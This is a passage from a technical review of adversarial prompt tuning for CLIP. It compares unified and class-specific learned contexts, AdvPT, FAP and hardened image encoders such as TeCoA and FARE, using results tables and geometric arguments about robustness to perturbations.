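| 4/255 | 1 shot | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 | −5.0 / −3.3 |
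| 4/255 | 4 shots | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 | +0.1 / −0.8 |
| 4/255 | 16 shots | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 | +3.1 / +0.5 |
| 4/255 | All data | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 | +4.5 / +2.2 |

With one image per class, the class-specific context was about 5 points less accurate than hand-written prompts at both perturbation budgets. It was also less robust, by 5.9 points at 1/255 and 2.2 points at 4/255.

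Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Li and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs, but their test of where to put the class name gives a rough idea. Moving it to the front or middle of the prompt changed the unified context's clean accuracy by up to 0.9 points and its robustness by up to 0.2, differences they treat as insignificant. By that standard, the two designs are about equal at 1/255 with 16 shots, and their clean accuracy is about equal at 4/255 with 4 shots. The robustness gaps of 0.8 and 0.5 points at 4/255 are a little larger, but a different sample of training images could plausibly reverse them. The gaps at one shot and with all the data are much clearer.

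When the class-specific context is more robust than the unified context, as it is with all the data, this is mainly because it classifies more images correctly before the attack. With 16 shots at 4/255, about 38% of its correct answers survive the attack, compared with 40% for the unified context. With all the data, the share is about 45% for both.

The crossover point also depends on the image encoder. With a ResNet-50, 16 shots and a budget of 1/255, the class-specific context reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 39.3% robustness, compared with 58.4% and 38.3% for the unified context. The two designs performed equally well in the same test with the ViT-B/32.

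Separate contexts also remove much of the unified context's disadvantage against the linear head, which learns a set of weights for each class without using the class name. With all the training data and a budget of 4/255, the class-specific context is 4.5 points more accurate than the head and 0.5 points less robust. At 1/255, it is both more accurate and slightly more robust. But with 16 shots, the head is still about 2 points more robust at either budget.

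### How long should the context be?

Li and colleagues varied the number of context vectors at 16 shots and a budget of 4/255. The unified context improved with more vectors, while the class-specific context hardly changed.

| Context vectors | Unified: clean / robustness | Class-specific: clean / robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6 / 16.8 | 53.8 / 20.8 |
| 4 | 48.1 / 18.6 | 54.1 / 20.5 |
| 8 | 50.2 / 19.7 | 54.2 / 20.5 |
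| 16 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |

Each extension of the unified context adds less robustness. Going from 1 vector to 4 adds 1.8 points, while going from 8 to 16 adds 0.5. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer contexts on five datasets and found no clear gain in robustness from 32 vectors to 64. Several shorter prompts made better use of the same number of parameters.

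Li and colleagues point out that if a dataset has more than 16 classes, a class-specific context with one vector per class has more learned parameters than a unified context of 16 vectors. All the datasets except EuroSAT have more than 16 classes. This helps explain why one vector per class performs so well, but not why adding another 15 per class doesn't improve performance.

A likely reason is that CLIP compares an image with one vector per class. In a ViT-B/32, that vector has 512 numbers, the same as a single context vector. One context vector per class may be enough to move each class's vector in almost any useful direction, and more context vectors would only provide other ways to make the same movement. A unified context has to move the vectors of all the classes with the same few numbers, and each additional context vector gives it more ways to affect different class names differently.

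A class-specific context can be very short. With one vector per class, ImageNet needs 512,000 learned parameters instead of 8.19 million, and the average results at 16 shots suggest that performance would drop little.

### What does "one word" mean?

In the abstract of the APT paper, Li and colleagues report that one learned prompt word raises average accuracy by 13 points and robustness by 8.5 points over hand-written prompts, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The abstract does not give the number of training images used.

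The "word" is a single context vector that all the classes in a dataset share. It replaces the hand-written words "a photo of a", and each of the 11 datasets has its own learned vector. TeCoA has already made the image encoder robust.

The reported gains of 13 points in clean accuracy and 8.5 in robustness can't come from training with 16 shots. In the context-length results, one shared vector trained with 16 shots scored 43.63% clean accuracy and 16.75% robustness, while hand-written prompts scored 32.98% and 10.34%, so the gains were only 10.7 and 6.4 points. The larger gains must come from more training images, most likely the full training sets, with 100 images per class on ImageNet. The abstract also reports gains of 26.4 and 16.7 points in the "most effective setting", which match the results for the 16-vector class-specific context trained on all the data.

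One shared vector gives a substantial gain, but reaching the published figures takes far more than a handful of images. Using 16 vectors at 16 shots adds another 7.4 points of clean accuracy and 3.4 points of robustness without extra labelling.

The learned vector is also not a word that anyone could type, and typing the nearest word instead is unlikely to make CLIP more robust. Li and colleagues found that the nearest vocabulary entry was "fires" for car models, "wannabe" for flowers and "strategic" for aircraft. For a 16-vector ImageNet context, the nearest entries included "daisies" and "artillery". Zhou and colleagues had found a few matches that made more sense for CoOp, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but they warned that the nearest word may not reflect what a vector does.

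### Does capacity explain the difference?

Li and colleagues attribute the crossover to capacity. A class-specific context has more parameters, so it can learn more from a large training set but overfits a small one. This fits the average results, in which the class-specific context improves relative to the shared one as the number of training images grows, but it explains the differences between datasets less well.

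The class-specific context did better than the shared one at every number of shots on Flowers102, including one image per class, but worse at every number on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues give results for each dataset at 4/255 with all the data, or 100 shots on ImageNet. Their averages for the class-specific context are within 0.02 points of those of Li and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues probably tested the trained prompts that the GitHub account TreeLLi released in *APT*, the method's code repository, so their results are not an independent replication.

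The table shows the class-specific context's lead over the unified context, in points. The number of images per class comes from the dataset sizes that Zhou and colleagues list, except for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Hand-written prompt: clean accuracy | Lead: clean accuracy | Lead: robustness to PGD | Lead: robustness to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 33 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
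| FGVCAircraft | 33 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Food101 | 500 | 21.7 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Flowers102 | 40 | 30.4 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| UCF101 | 76 | 36.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| SUN397 | 40 | 32.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DTD | 60 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Caltech101 | 41 | 77.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| EuroSAT | 1,350 | 20.3 | 1.1 | about 2 | 3.6 |
| OxfordPets | 80 | 61.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 39.8 | −1.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

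The PGD figure for EuroSAT is an estimate because the reported one is almost certainly a mistake. Zhao and colleagues report that the unified context has 24.51% robustness to PGD but 29.79% to AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. If the other figures are right, the average reported by Li and colleagues implies a PGD value of about 36%, which shrinks the lead from 14 points to 2.

A shortage of images does not seem to be the main problem with the class-specific context. Its largest gains in clean accuracy are on StanfordCars and FGVCAircraft, which have only 33 images per class, while it loses clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has three times as many.

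The accuracy of the hand-written prompt is a better guide to how much separate contexts help, because it measures how well the class names work with this encoder before any prompt learning. The names work badly for car and aircraft models, where separate contexts add 11 or 12 points of clean accuracy. They work best on Caltech101, OxfordPets and ImageNet, where separate contexts add at most 1.2 points. Caltech101 has little room for improvement, but the other two have plenty, so lack of room doesn't explain their small gains. A separate context can correct a name that CLIP represents poorly, which a shared context can't do because it relies on the names to tell classes apart.

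EuroSAT is the exception because its hand-written prompts are poor but its clean accuracy improves only slightly. It has only ten classes, so its unified context has about 819 learned numbers per class, more than the 512 in a class's vector. That context may already be flexible enough to adjust the classes almost independently.

The value of the class names may also explain why the class-specific context needs fewer images to catch up with the shared one at 4/255 than at 1/255. Hand-written prompts are 12 points less accurate with the 4/255 encoder, so separate contexts have more errors to correct. Overfitting alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

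The results on context length also weaken the capacity explanation. Increasing the context from 1 vector per class to 16 multiplies the number of parameters by 16 but does not change robustness at 16 shots. The number of parameters therefore matters less than whether each class's context can be tuned independently. Li and colleagues did not vary the context length at one or four shots, where overfitting should be worst. If a one-vector class-specific context did as badly there as a longer one, the number of parameters would be an unlikely cause of the poor results.

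Poor results with few images could also come from too little training. In one-shot training on most datasets, each class-specific context is trained on an image of its own class only 50 times. A unified context on Flowers102 is trained on 102 images 50 times each, or 5,100 in all. After one-shot training, the class-specific context's robustness at 4/255 is 8.1%, close to the 8.5% that Li and colleagues measured for random letters in front of the class name. A similar result would be expected if training had barely changed the context's starting values. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on the training images, which would help to separate the two explanations because an overfitted prompt would do well on them and an undertrained one would not.

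Too little training may also contribute to the ImageNet result. At 16 shots, Li and colleagues trained for a quarter as many epochs on ImageNet as on the other datasets, so each class-specific context was trained on images of its own class 800 times instead of 3,200. TeCoA had also trained the image encoder on ImageNet with one template for all classes, which probably favours prompts that share a context.

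Capacity is thus a reasonable but incomplete explanation for the average trend. The quality of the class names seems to explain much of the difference between datasets, although 11 datasets are too few to establish this firmly.

### What separate contexts give up

Class-specific contexts have no vectors for an unseen class, so adding one means labelling images of it and training again. The existing contexts may also need more training, since they were never trained to distinguish their classes from the new one. Li and colleagues had to leave this design out of their tests on unseen classes. A unified context can be used with any new class name, although Chen and colleagues found that it loses much of its robustness on unseen classes.

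Separate contexts also perform poorly on unfamiliar images of the classes they were trained on. Li and colleagues trained both designs on ImageNet with 16 shots, 4 context vectors and a budget of 4/255, then tested them on four other datasets with the same classes. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robustness.

| Test images | Hand-written prompt | Class-specific context |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.9 / 10.3 | 37.2 / 9.5 |
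| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 32.7 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 6.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 17.4 / 7.2 | 12.7 / 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and sculptures) | 21.5 / 5.8 | 15.1 / 3.6 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 9.2 / 1.2 | 7.2 / 0.6 |

The class-specific context scores below the hand-written prompt everywhere, while the unified context scores above it on all four collections. Part of the deficit is already present on ImageNet itself, where the class-specific context loses about 7% of the hand-written prompt's clean accuracy and 8% of its robustness. The losses grow to 27% and 33% on sketches, so the change in image type also lowers performance. Each class's context learns mainly from 16 photographs and probably picks up details of them that sketches lack.

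ImageNet is the least favourable dataset for separate contexts. Li and colleagues did not run this test on flowers or cars, where a class-specific context clearly outperforms a shared one and might keep some of that advantage on unfamiliar images.

### Choosing between them

A single context shared by all classes is the better choice if classes may be added later, or if the model may be used on images that look different from the training images. It is also safer with fewer than 16 labelled images per class. The shared context should have about 16 vectors.

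Separate contexts are worth trying when the classes are fixed, each has at least 16 images, and hand-written prompts classify clean images poorly. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, they do better on average than a shared context only with more than 16 images per class. One context vector per class is a sensible starting point.

These thresholds come from averages, and individual datasets can differ from them considerably, as Flowers102 and ImageNet do. In TreeLLi's code, a single setting switches between the two designs. Anyone with spare labelled images can train both and attack each on held-out images, using its own learned prompt.

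## Can a learned prompt protect an image encoder that is not already robust?

Every APT result so far started from an image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. Li and colleagues also tried APT on ordinary CLIP encoders, and it failed. Yet a few months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had reported large gains from AdvPT on ordinary CLIP. The results differ because of what the attacker in each study knew about the prompt.

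### What a text prompt can and cannot move

The prompts divide the space of image vectors into regions, one per class. Learning a new prompt moves the boundaries between the regions but does not change where an attacker can put an image's vector, because that depends only on the image encoder.

The argument is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where a single angle describes a vector's direction. Suppose that clean cat images lie at +30 degrees and clean dog images at −30. The boundary between the classes lies halfway between their prompt vectors, so hand-written prompts at +80 for "cat" and −30 for "dog" put it at +25. The model classifies all the clean images correctly, but the cat images are only 5 degrees from the boundary. An attacker who can turn a vector by 10 degrees can move a cat image to +20, where the model classifies it as a dog.

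Learned prompts at +40 and −40 put the boundary at 0. The same attack still moves the cat to +20, but that is now on the correct side, and a dog gets no further than −20. In general, a boundary at angle b protects both classes against a turn of r degrees only if

$$r<30^\circ-|b|$$

Prompt learning can raise the limit from 5 degrees to 30, but no higher. An attacker who can turn vectors by 90 degrees can move a cat's vector anywhere between −60 and +120 degrees. That range includes −30, where the clean dogs lie, so no boundary can protect both classes.

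The same holds in any number of dimensions. With φ for the image encoder, the vectors that an attacker can reach from image x are

$$R_\varepsilon(x)=\{\phi(x+\delta):\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The context vectors do not appear in this formula. If the sets for two images of different classes share any vector, no text prompt can classify both images correctly under every permitted attack. If the sets do not overlap, a suitable prompt may exist, but training still has to find it.

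When Xing and colleagues attacked an ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP with AutoAttack at 1/255, its average accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 0.05%. But they used a hand-written prompt, and its boundaries might be as badly placed as the one at +25 degrees, so we can't rule out prompt learning without trying to learn better boundaries.

### APT on ordinary CLIP

Li and colleagues tried APT with an image encoder that was not already robust. APT was no more robust than hand-written prompts, and in some cases training collapsed. They give no figures and do not name the datasets or settings, so a reader cannot tell how hard they tried to make it work.

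They also report that visual prompting and the linear head failed on ordinary encoders. They attribute this to how few parameters all these methods learn compared with the size of the encoders. The linear head's failure suggests a different cause. The head learns a vector for each class directly, so the text encoder does not restrict where its boundaries can go. If even the head finds no good boundary on ordinary CLIP, there may be none, in which case a prompt with more parameters would not help.

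The two-dimensional example also suggests why training might collapse. Put the prompts at +θ and −θ, and let the attacker turn a cat by 90 degrees to −60. The similarity with "cat" minus the similarity with "dog" is then

$$2\sin(-60^\circ)\sin\theta\approx-1.73\sin\theta$$

At θ = 40 degrees and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 111. It falls as the prompts move together, and reaches its minimum of log 2, or 0.69, when they coincide and the model does no better than chance. Training on the worst case therefore pushes the prompts together and destroys clean accuracy. Against an attacker limited to 10 degrees, prompts at ±40 degrees already have a loss close to zero, so training does not push them together. This is only a plausible account of the collapse, because Li and colleagues do not describe what it looked like.

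### AdvPT's gains on ordinary CLIP

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT on eight of the 11 datasets, with ordinary ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 encoders. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 test images, one per class. They attacked the images with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. That is twice AdvPT's training budget and four times the larger of APT's two budgets. The table shows the ViT-B/16 results, and each cell lists hand-written prompts first and AdvPT second.

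| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 71.4 / 87.6 | 6.4 / 37.4 | 0.0 / 23.3 |
| OxfordPets | 89.1 / 91.3 | 24.4 / 41.9 | 0.0 / 7.2 |
| Food101 | 86.1 / 84.4 | 14.0 / 38.8 | 0.0 / 4.4 |
| SUN397 | 62.6 / 70.7 | 14.7 / 35.7 | 0.0 / 17.6 |
| DTD | 44.4 / 67.9 | 11.1 / 39.7 | 0.0 / 28.9 |
| EuroSAT | 47.8 / 68.1 | 22.2 / 55.4 | 0.0 / 27.5 |
| UCF101 | 66.7 / 77.0 | 9.1 / 27.2 | 0.0 / 18.5 |
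| ImageNet | 66.1 / 69.1 | 6.6 / 19.9 | 0.0 / 11.0 |
| Average | 66.8 / 77.0 | 13.6 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 17.3 |

With the ViT-L/14, the average under PGD rose from 29.9% to 52.2%, and under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 15.3%.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the encoders' weights but not the learned prompt. These results would be remarkable against an attacker who also knew the prompt. The PGD attack uses no prompt and, like AdvPT's training attacks, only pushes an image's vector away from the clean one. AutoAttack pushes the image away from the correct class's prompt. Zhang and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for this, but under their stated assumptions it should be the hand-written one.

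The PGD attack is also weak for its budget. Undefended CLIP still classified 13.6% of the attacked images correctly with the ViT-B/16, and 50.3% of the cats and dogs with the ViT-L/14. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an undefended ViT-L/14 on ImageNet to 0.0% with an eighth of that budget. Moving a vector far does not necessarily move it across a boundary. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who only wants distance could turn a cat by 90 degrees to +120 instead of −60, and it would still be on the cat side of the boundary at 0.

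Randomly resizing the images before classifying them undid much of this attack. With hand-written prompts and the ViT-B/16, resizing raised average accuracy under PGD from 13.6% to 58.8%, compared with 37.0% for AdvPT alone. Resizing and AdvPT together reached 74.5%, close to AdvPT's clean accuracy. The attacker did not account for either defence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AdvPT against RAP, an attack that computes its perturbations on a separate ResNet-50 and so needs neither CLIP's weights nor its prompts. With the ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised average accuracy under RAP from 50.3% to 59.6%. Clean accuracy rose by about as much, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack hardly changed, from 75% to 77%. AdvPT therefore helped against RAP mostly by fitting the prompt to the dataset.

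A better fit to the datasets does not explain AdvPT's gain under PGD. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean images from seven of the datasets. With the ViT-B/16, the probe averaged 86.9% accuracy on clean images, almost 9 points more than AdvPT, but only 7.5% under PGD, compared with AdvPT's 39.4%. Training on the vectors of attacked images evidently adapted the prompt, at least in part, to where this attack moves them.

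### Do the two results conflict?

A prompt can learn to withstand a particular attack even when the encoder isn't robust enough for it to withstand a better one. Suppose the attacker can turn vectors by 40 degrees, enough to defeat any boundary, but the attack doesn't use the prompt and happens to turn every image vector in the same direction. Cats then move from +30 to +70 degrees, and dogs from −30 to +10.

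| Boundary | Clean images | Every image turned by +40 | Attacker aims at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | Both correct | Cat correct, dog wrong | Both wrong |
| +20 degrees | Both correct | Both correct | Cat wrong, dog correct |

Training on the turned images would put the boundary near +20. An attacker who knew that boundary would turn the cats the other way, to −10.

The two results are therefore compatible. AdvPT shows that a text prompt on ordinary CLIP can resist attacks made without knowledge of it. Li and colleagues trained and tested against attacks on the current prompt, and found no gain in robustness on ordinary CLIP. The results would conflict if AdvPT's prompt withstood attacks aimed at it, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes AdvPT's defence as easily bypassed and says it fails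 against attacks that are not generated in advance. Anyone using AdvPT on ordinary CLIP has to keep the learned prompt secret, and even APT's prompts scored more than 10 points higher when the attacker used a different prompt.

### Learned vectors inside the image encoder

The geometric argument applies only to methods that leave the image encoder's output unchanged. Some later methods, such as FAP, insert learned vectors among the image patches that a Vision Transformer processes. The network mixes them with the patches, so the image's final vector depends on them too. If P stands for the inserted vectors, the reachable set becomes

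$$R_\varepsilon(x;P)=\{\phi_P(x+\delta):\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

Training can now change the set. In the two-dimensional example, it might reduce the attacker's reach from 40 degrees to 10. A well-placed boundary would then withstand the attack. The encoder's original weights stay frozen, but it no longer computes the same function. Zhang and colleagues therefore class visual prompts with methods that change the model.

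A prompt that changes what the encoder computes from an image could protect it, but this is not guaranteed. Visual prompting makes such a change by adding learned pixels to the input, and it failed on ordinary CLIP in Li and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues tested FAP and their own version with inserted vectors mainly on encoders that were already robust, so their results do not show whether such vectors could protect an ordinary one.

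### Which robust encoder is the best base?

Most work on APT uses a TeCoA encoder with a ViT-B/32. Chen and colleagues also tried a larger TeCoA encoder and one trained with FARE, the label-free method of Schlarmann and colleagues. With φ₀ for the original encoder, FARE solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

Geometrically, FARE limits how far an attacker can move an image's vector in any direction. TeCoA only trains the encoder to keep attacked images on the correct side of the boundaries between ImageNet's classes. One might expect FARE to suit prompt learning better, since a learned prompt moves the boundaries.

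The table gives clean accuracy and robustness at 4/255, averaged over ten datasets, excluding ImageNet. Chen and colleagues trained APT with 16 shots on the base classes, and the results are for those classes.

| Image encoder | Hand-written prompts | APT | Gain in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 44.6 / 14.9 | 60.0 / 28.8 | 13.8 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 | 50.7 / 18.8 | 69.3 / 35.5 | 16.7 |
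| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 49.3 / 35.5 | 76.0 / 59.9 | 24.5 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | not reported | 69.8 / 35.4 | unknown |

The first row is calculated from the results for individual datasets because the ten-dataset averages that Chen and colleagues report for this encoder are too low. They appear to have divided the sum of ten results by 11. If the other rows contain the same mistake, their true values are a tenth higher, but the ranking is the same.

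Of the two smaller encoders, FARE does better on both measures, but it already did before any prompt learning. APT multiplies robustness by about 1.9 on either encoder, so these results do not show that prompt learning works better with FARE. The ViT-L/14 is far more robust than both, but size may not be the only reason, since Chen and colleagues do not say how the encoders' training differed.

The OpenCLIP row could overturn the geometric argument. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and its ordinary encoders have no defence against attacks. If APT really reached 35.4% robustness on one of them, Li and colleagues' negative result would be wrong, or at least far from general. But Chen and colleagues say only that this encoder was pretrained on LAION-2B, a public set of image-text pairs. They don't say whether anyone made it robust afterwards, and they don't report its robustness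 with hand-written prompts, which would settle the question.

The encoder had probably already been hardened. APT's scores on this encoder and on the FARE encoder differ by about half a point at most, and no other published work suggests that an ordinary encoder with a text prompt could withstand 100 steps of PGD aimed at that prompt. Until the encoder's training is known, the result is not evidence that text prompts can protect ordinary models.

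Xing and colleagues compared a wider range of hardened encoders, all with hand-written prompts. They retrained a ViT-B/32 with each method, using a light attack of two PGD steps at 1/255, and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 62.0 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT (Wang and colleagues) | 54.3 | 33.9 |
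| AdvFLYP with regularisation (Xing and colleagues) | 55.8 | 37.7 |

Here FARE has the best clean accuracy of the hardened encoders but the worst robustness, whereas in Chen and colleagues' tests it beat TeCoA on both. The strength of the training attack therefore matters as well as the method when choosing an encoder. AdvFLYP improves on TeCoA in both clean accuracy and robustness and looks like a promising base, but Chen and colleagues did not try learning prompts on it.

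The encoder also has to be robust at the expected attack strength. The TeCoA encoder in this comparison kept 32.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, but 16.6% at 2/255 and 2.5% at 4/255. Testing with PGD alone can greatly overstate robustness. An encoder trained with another method, TGA-ZSR, averaged 37.9% under PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, so a prompt learned on it would have almost no robustness to build on.

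### How much comes from the encoder, and how much from the prompt?

One way to separate the encoder's contribution from the learned prompt's is to calculate what share of APT's final robustness hand-written prompts reach with the same encoder. The table gives this share for APT with a unified context, based on Li and colleagues' averages over 11 datasets.

| Budget | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | All data |
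|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91% | 79% | 66% | 59% |
| 4/255 | 90% | 68% | 51% | 42% |

By this measure, the encoder provides nearly all the robustness when labelled images are scarce and roughly half when they are plentiful. In Chen and colleagues' 16-shot tests, the share was 52% for the smaller TeCoA encoder, 53% for FARE and 59% for the ViT-L/14.

However, how much of the gain is credited to the encoder and how much to the prompt depends on which is changed first. At 4/255 and 16 shots, hardening the encoder raises robustness from about zero to 10.3%, and learning the prompt then raises it to 20.2%. If the prompt is learned first, on ordinary CLIP, it adds nothing, and hardening the encoder accounts for the entire 20.2%. The prompt multiplies the robustness the encoder already has, so it needs a hardened encoder to help.

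Changing the encoder can also improve robustness more than learning a prompt does. With hand-written prompts, the TeCoA ViT-L/14 had a robust accuracy of 35.5%, compared with 28.8% for APT on the smaller TeCoA encoder. But its clean accuracy was 49.3%, almost 11 points below APT's, so the larger encoder still needs a learned prompt for good accuracy on ordinary images.

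## What do later methods change in the prompt or the training loss?

APT learns vectors only in the text prompt and trains them with cross-entropy on attacked images. Later methods also put learned vectors into the image encoder, change the loss or the training attack, learn several prompts at once, or adjust the prompt to each image when the model is in use. They do not all start from the same image encoder, and the choice of encoder can affect their scores more than these changes do.

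| Method | Main change from APT | Starting image encoder | Main budget | Labelled training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | Vectors in both encoders, new loss | Ordinary CLIP | 1/255 | 1 to 16 per class |
| CAPT | Vectors in both encoders, guidance from a frozen model | TeCoA | 1/255 and 4/255 | 1 per class to all |
| ER-APT | FAP with a wider search for training attacks | Ordinary CLIP | 1/255 | 1 to 16 per class |
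| AMPT | Several text prompts, mixed for each image | TeCoA | 4/255 | 16 per class or all |
| TAPT | Adjusts the prompt to each test image | Ordinary CLIP | 1/255 | ImageNet only |

### Learned vectors in both encoders

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced FAP. The Zhou and colleagues who developed CoOp are a different group.

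FAP adds two learned vectors to the image patches, with a new pair at each of the Vision Transformer's first nine layers. The text encoder also receives two extra vectors per layer, which FAP computes from the image encoder's vectors with a learned linear projection h:

$$P_t=h(P_v)$$

P_v stands for the vectors added to the image encoder and P_t for those added to the text encoder. The geometric limit on text prompts does not apply to FAP because the image's final vector depends on P_v.

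The loss compares the model's predictions for each image before and after the attack. Let p be the predicted probabilities for the clean image and p̃ those for the attacked one, with f and f̃ the corresponding image vectors. FAP minimises

$$L_{\text{FAP}}=-\log p_y+\lambda\,\big(1+\cos(f,\tilde f)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions on the clean and adversarial images, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Zhou and colleagues took this two-part design from TRADES, a 2019 adversarial training method. The training attack takes only two PGD steps. It maximises the same KL divergence, so it searches for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most, whether or not the prediction on the clean image was correct.

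The new factor in brackets ranges from 0 to 2 and gets smaller as the attacked image's vector turns away from the clean one. In the cat example used for APT's training step, the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is about 0.76. With λ = 1.5, the second term is 2.3 if the two image vectors point the same way and 1.1 if they are at right angles. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the predictions agree or by pushing the vectors apart.

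The factor rewards a larger movement, whereas FARE trains the encoder to keep the attacked vector close to the clean one. The two aims are compatible if the vector moves in a direction that keeps its similarities with the prompts in about the same proportions. Zhou and colleagues added the factor because, without it, some attacked images from Caltech101 had almost the same vectors as the clean ones. They interpret this as a shortcut, in which training makes the perturbations too small to learn from. But an encoder that resists attacks would also produce almost the same vectors, so the similarity alone does not show that there was a problem.

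The ablation, which removes or replaces parts of the method, suggests that the factor matters less than the rest of the loss. It compares versions of FAP's vectors trained with different losses on 16 images per class, using half of each dataset's classes. The results are for those same classes, averaged over 11 datasets.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images, as in APT | 58.0 | 30.1 |
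| Cross-entropy on clean and attacked images | 48.2 | 26.6 |
| Clean cross-entropy and KL | 71.2 | 37.7 |
| Full FAP loss | 70.6 | 39.2 |

The clean cross-entropy and the KL term together raise clean accuracy by 13 points and robustness by almost 8. The factor then raises robustness by another 1.5 points, less than the 2.2-point standard deviation Zhou and colleagues report for FAP across three runs.

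Much of the benefit comes from avoiding failed runs. In some runs with eight images per class on DTD, training on attacked images alone stalled almost immediately. Training on clean images first fixed this, which suggests that the model has to recognise the classes before it can learn to do so under attack. FAP's loss trains the model to do both at once. When Zhou and colleagues applied this loss to a similar model with independent vectors in the two encoders, the standard deviation of clean accuracy fell from 11.7 to 1.3 points.

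The new loss helps less where training already works. On all classes with 16 shots, FAP averages 34.6% robustness, compared with 33.0% for AdvMaPLe, a similar design that uses cross-entropy on attacked images. FAP leads by almost 7 points on EuroSAT and 4 on OxfordPets but is slightly behind on Caltech101 and DTD.

Raising the weight λ from 1 to 2.5 increased robustness from 36.3% to 41.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 72.0% to 68.4%. Values above 2.5 lowered both.

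AdvMaPLe computes the image vectors from the text vectors, and FAP does the reverse. With AdvMaPLe's direction and the new loss, training sometimes converged to a trivial solution in which the text prompt made the clean and attacked predictions identical, so the KL term fell to zero while the clean loss stayed high. This resembles the collapse in the earlier two-dimensional example. FAP's direction gives the text vectors less freedom, and switching to it raised robustness from 35.3% to 39.2%. But independent vectors with the same loss reached 39.0%, so the projection does not seem necessary.

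The number of layers affects robustness more than the number of vectors in each layer. On one dataset, increasing the layers from 2 to 12 raised robustness from 19.0% to 57.3%, while increasing the vectors per layer from 2 to 12 raised it from 56.9% to 61.8%. Zhou and colleagues label the dataset StanfordCars, but the scores are far too high for it and fit Flowers102.

Learned vectors placed among image patches have no vocabulary to compare them with, so reading them as words is even less useful here than it was for APT. Zhou and colleagues argue that learned text prompts contain hints about attacks that hand-written prompts lack, but the evidence is the improved scores rather than anything readable in the prompts.

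### What FAP achieves on ordinary CLIP

Li and colleagues reported that learning text prompts failed on ordinary encoders, but gave no figures. Zhou and colleagues measured this by training 16 text vectors on attacked images with an ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP, and compared the results with FAP. The table also includes APT's results with a TeCoA encoder of the same size. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robustness at 1/255, averaged over the same 11 datasets.

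| Shots | Text vectors, ordinary CLIP | FAP, ordinary CLIP | APT, TeCoA encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 / 3.8 | 35.4 / 7.9 | 51.3 / 35.1 |
| 4 | 56.4 / 4.6 | 53.4 / 19.6 | 58.2 / 40.8 |
| 16 | 60.7 / 6.4 | 65.3 / 34.6 | 66.5 / 49.0 |

Even with 16 images per class, text vectors barely improve on the 4.3% robustness of hand-written prompts. FAP reaches 34.6%, so learned vectors inside the image encoder can protect an ordinary CLIP. But APT on a TeCoA encoder is 14 points more robust with the same number of images and has slightly higher clean accuracy. With one image per class, APT's lead in robustness grows to 27 points, and FAP's clean accuracy is 26 points below the 61.9% of ordinary CLIP with hand-written prompts.

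The APT results come from another group with a somewhat different recipe, but that probably does not explain such large gaps. FAP's advantage is that it does not need an encoder already retrained on all of ImageNet.

On ImageNet itself, FAP with 16 shots scores 52.5% clean accuracy and 22.9% robustness, compared with 62.1% and 1.6% for hand-written prompts. The 16,000 training images are 1.25% of the full set. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues say that FAP matches the best earlier robustness on other datasets with 1% of the data. The comparison is as follows, with scores averaged over the datasets that supplied no training images:

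| Method | Share of ImageNet used | Training time on one GPU | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prompt | 1.25% | 0.65 days | 42.0 | 13.0 |
| Visual prompt | 100% | 49.9 days | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| FAP | 1.25% | 0.71 days | 48.2 | 25.1 |

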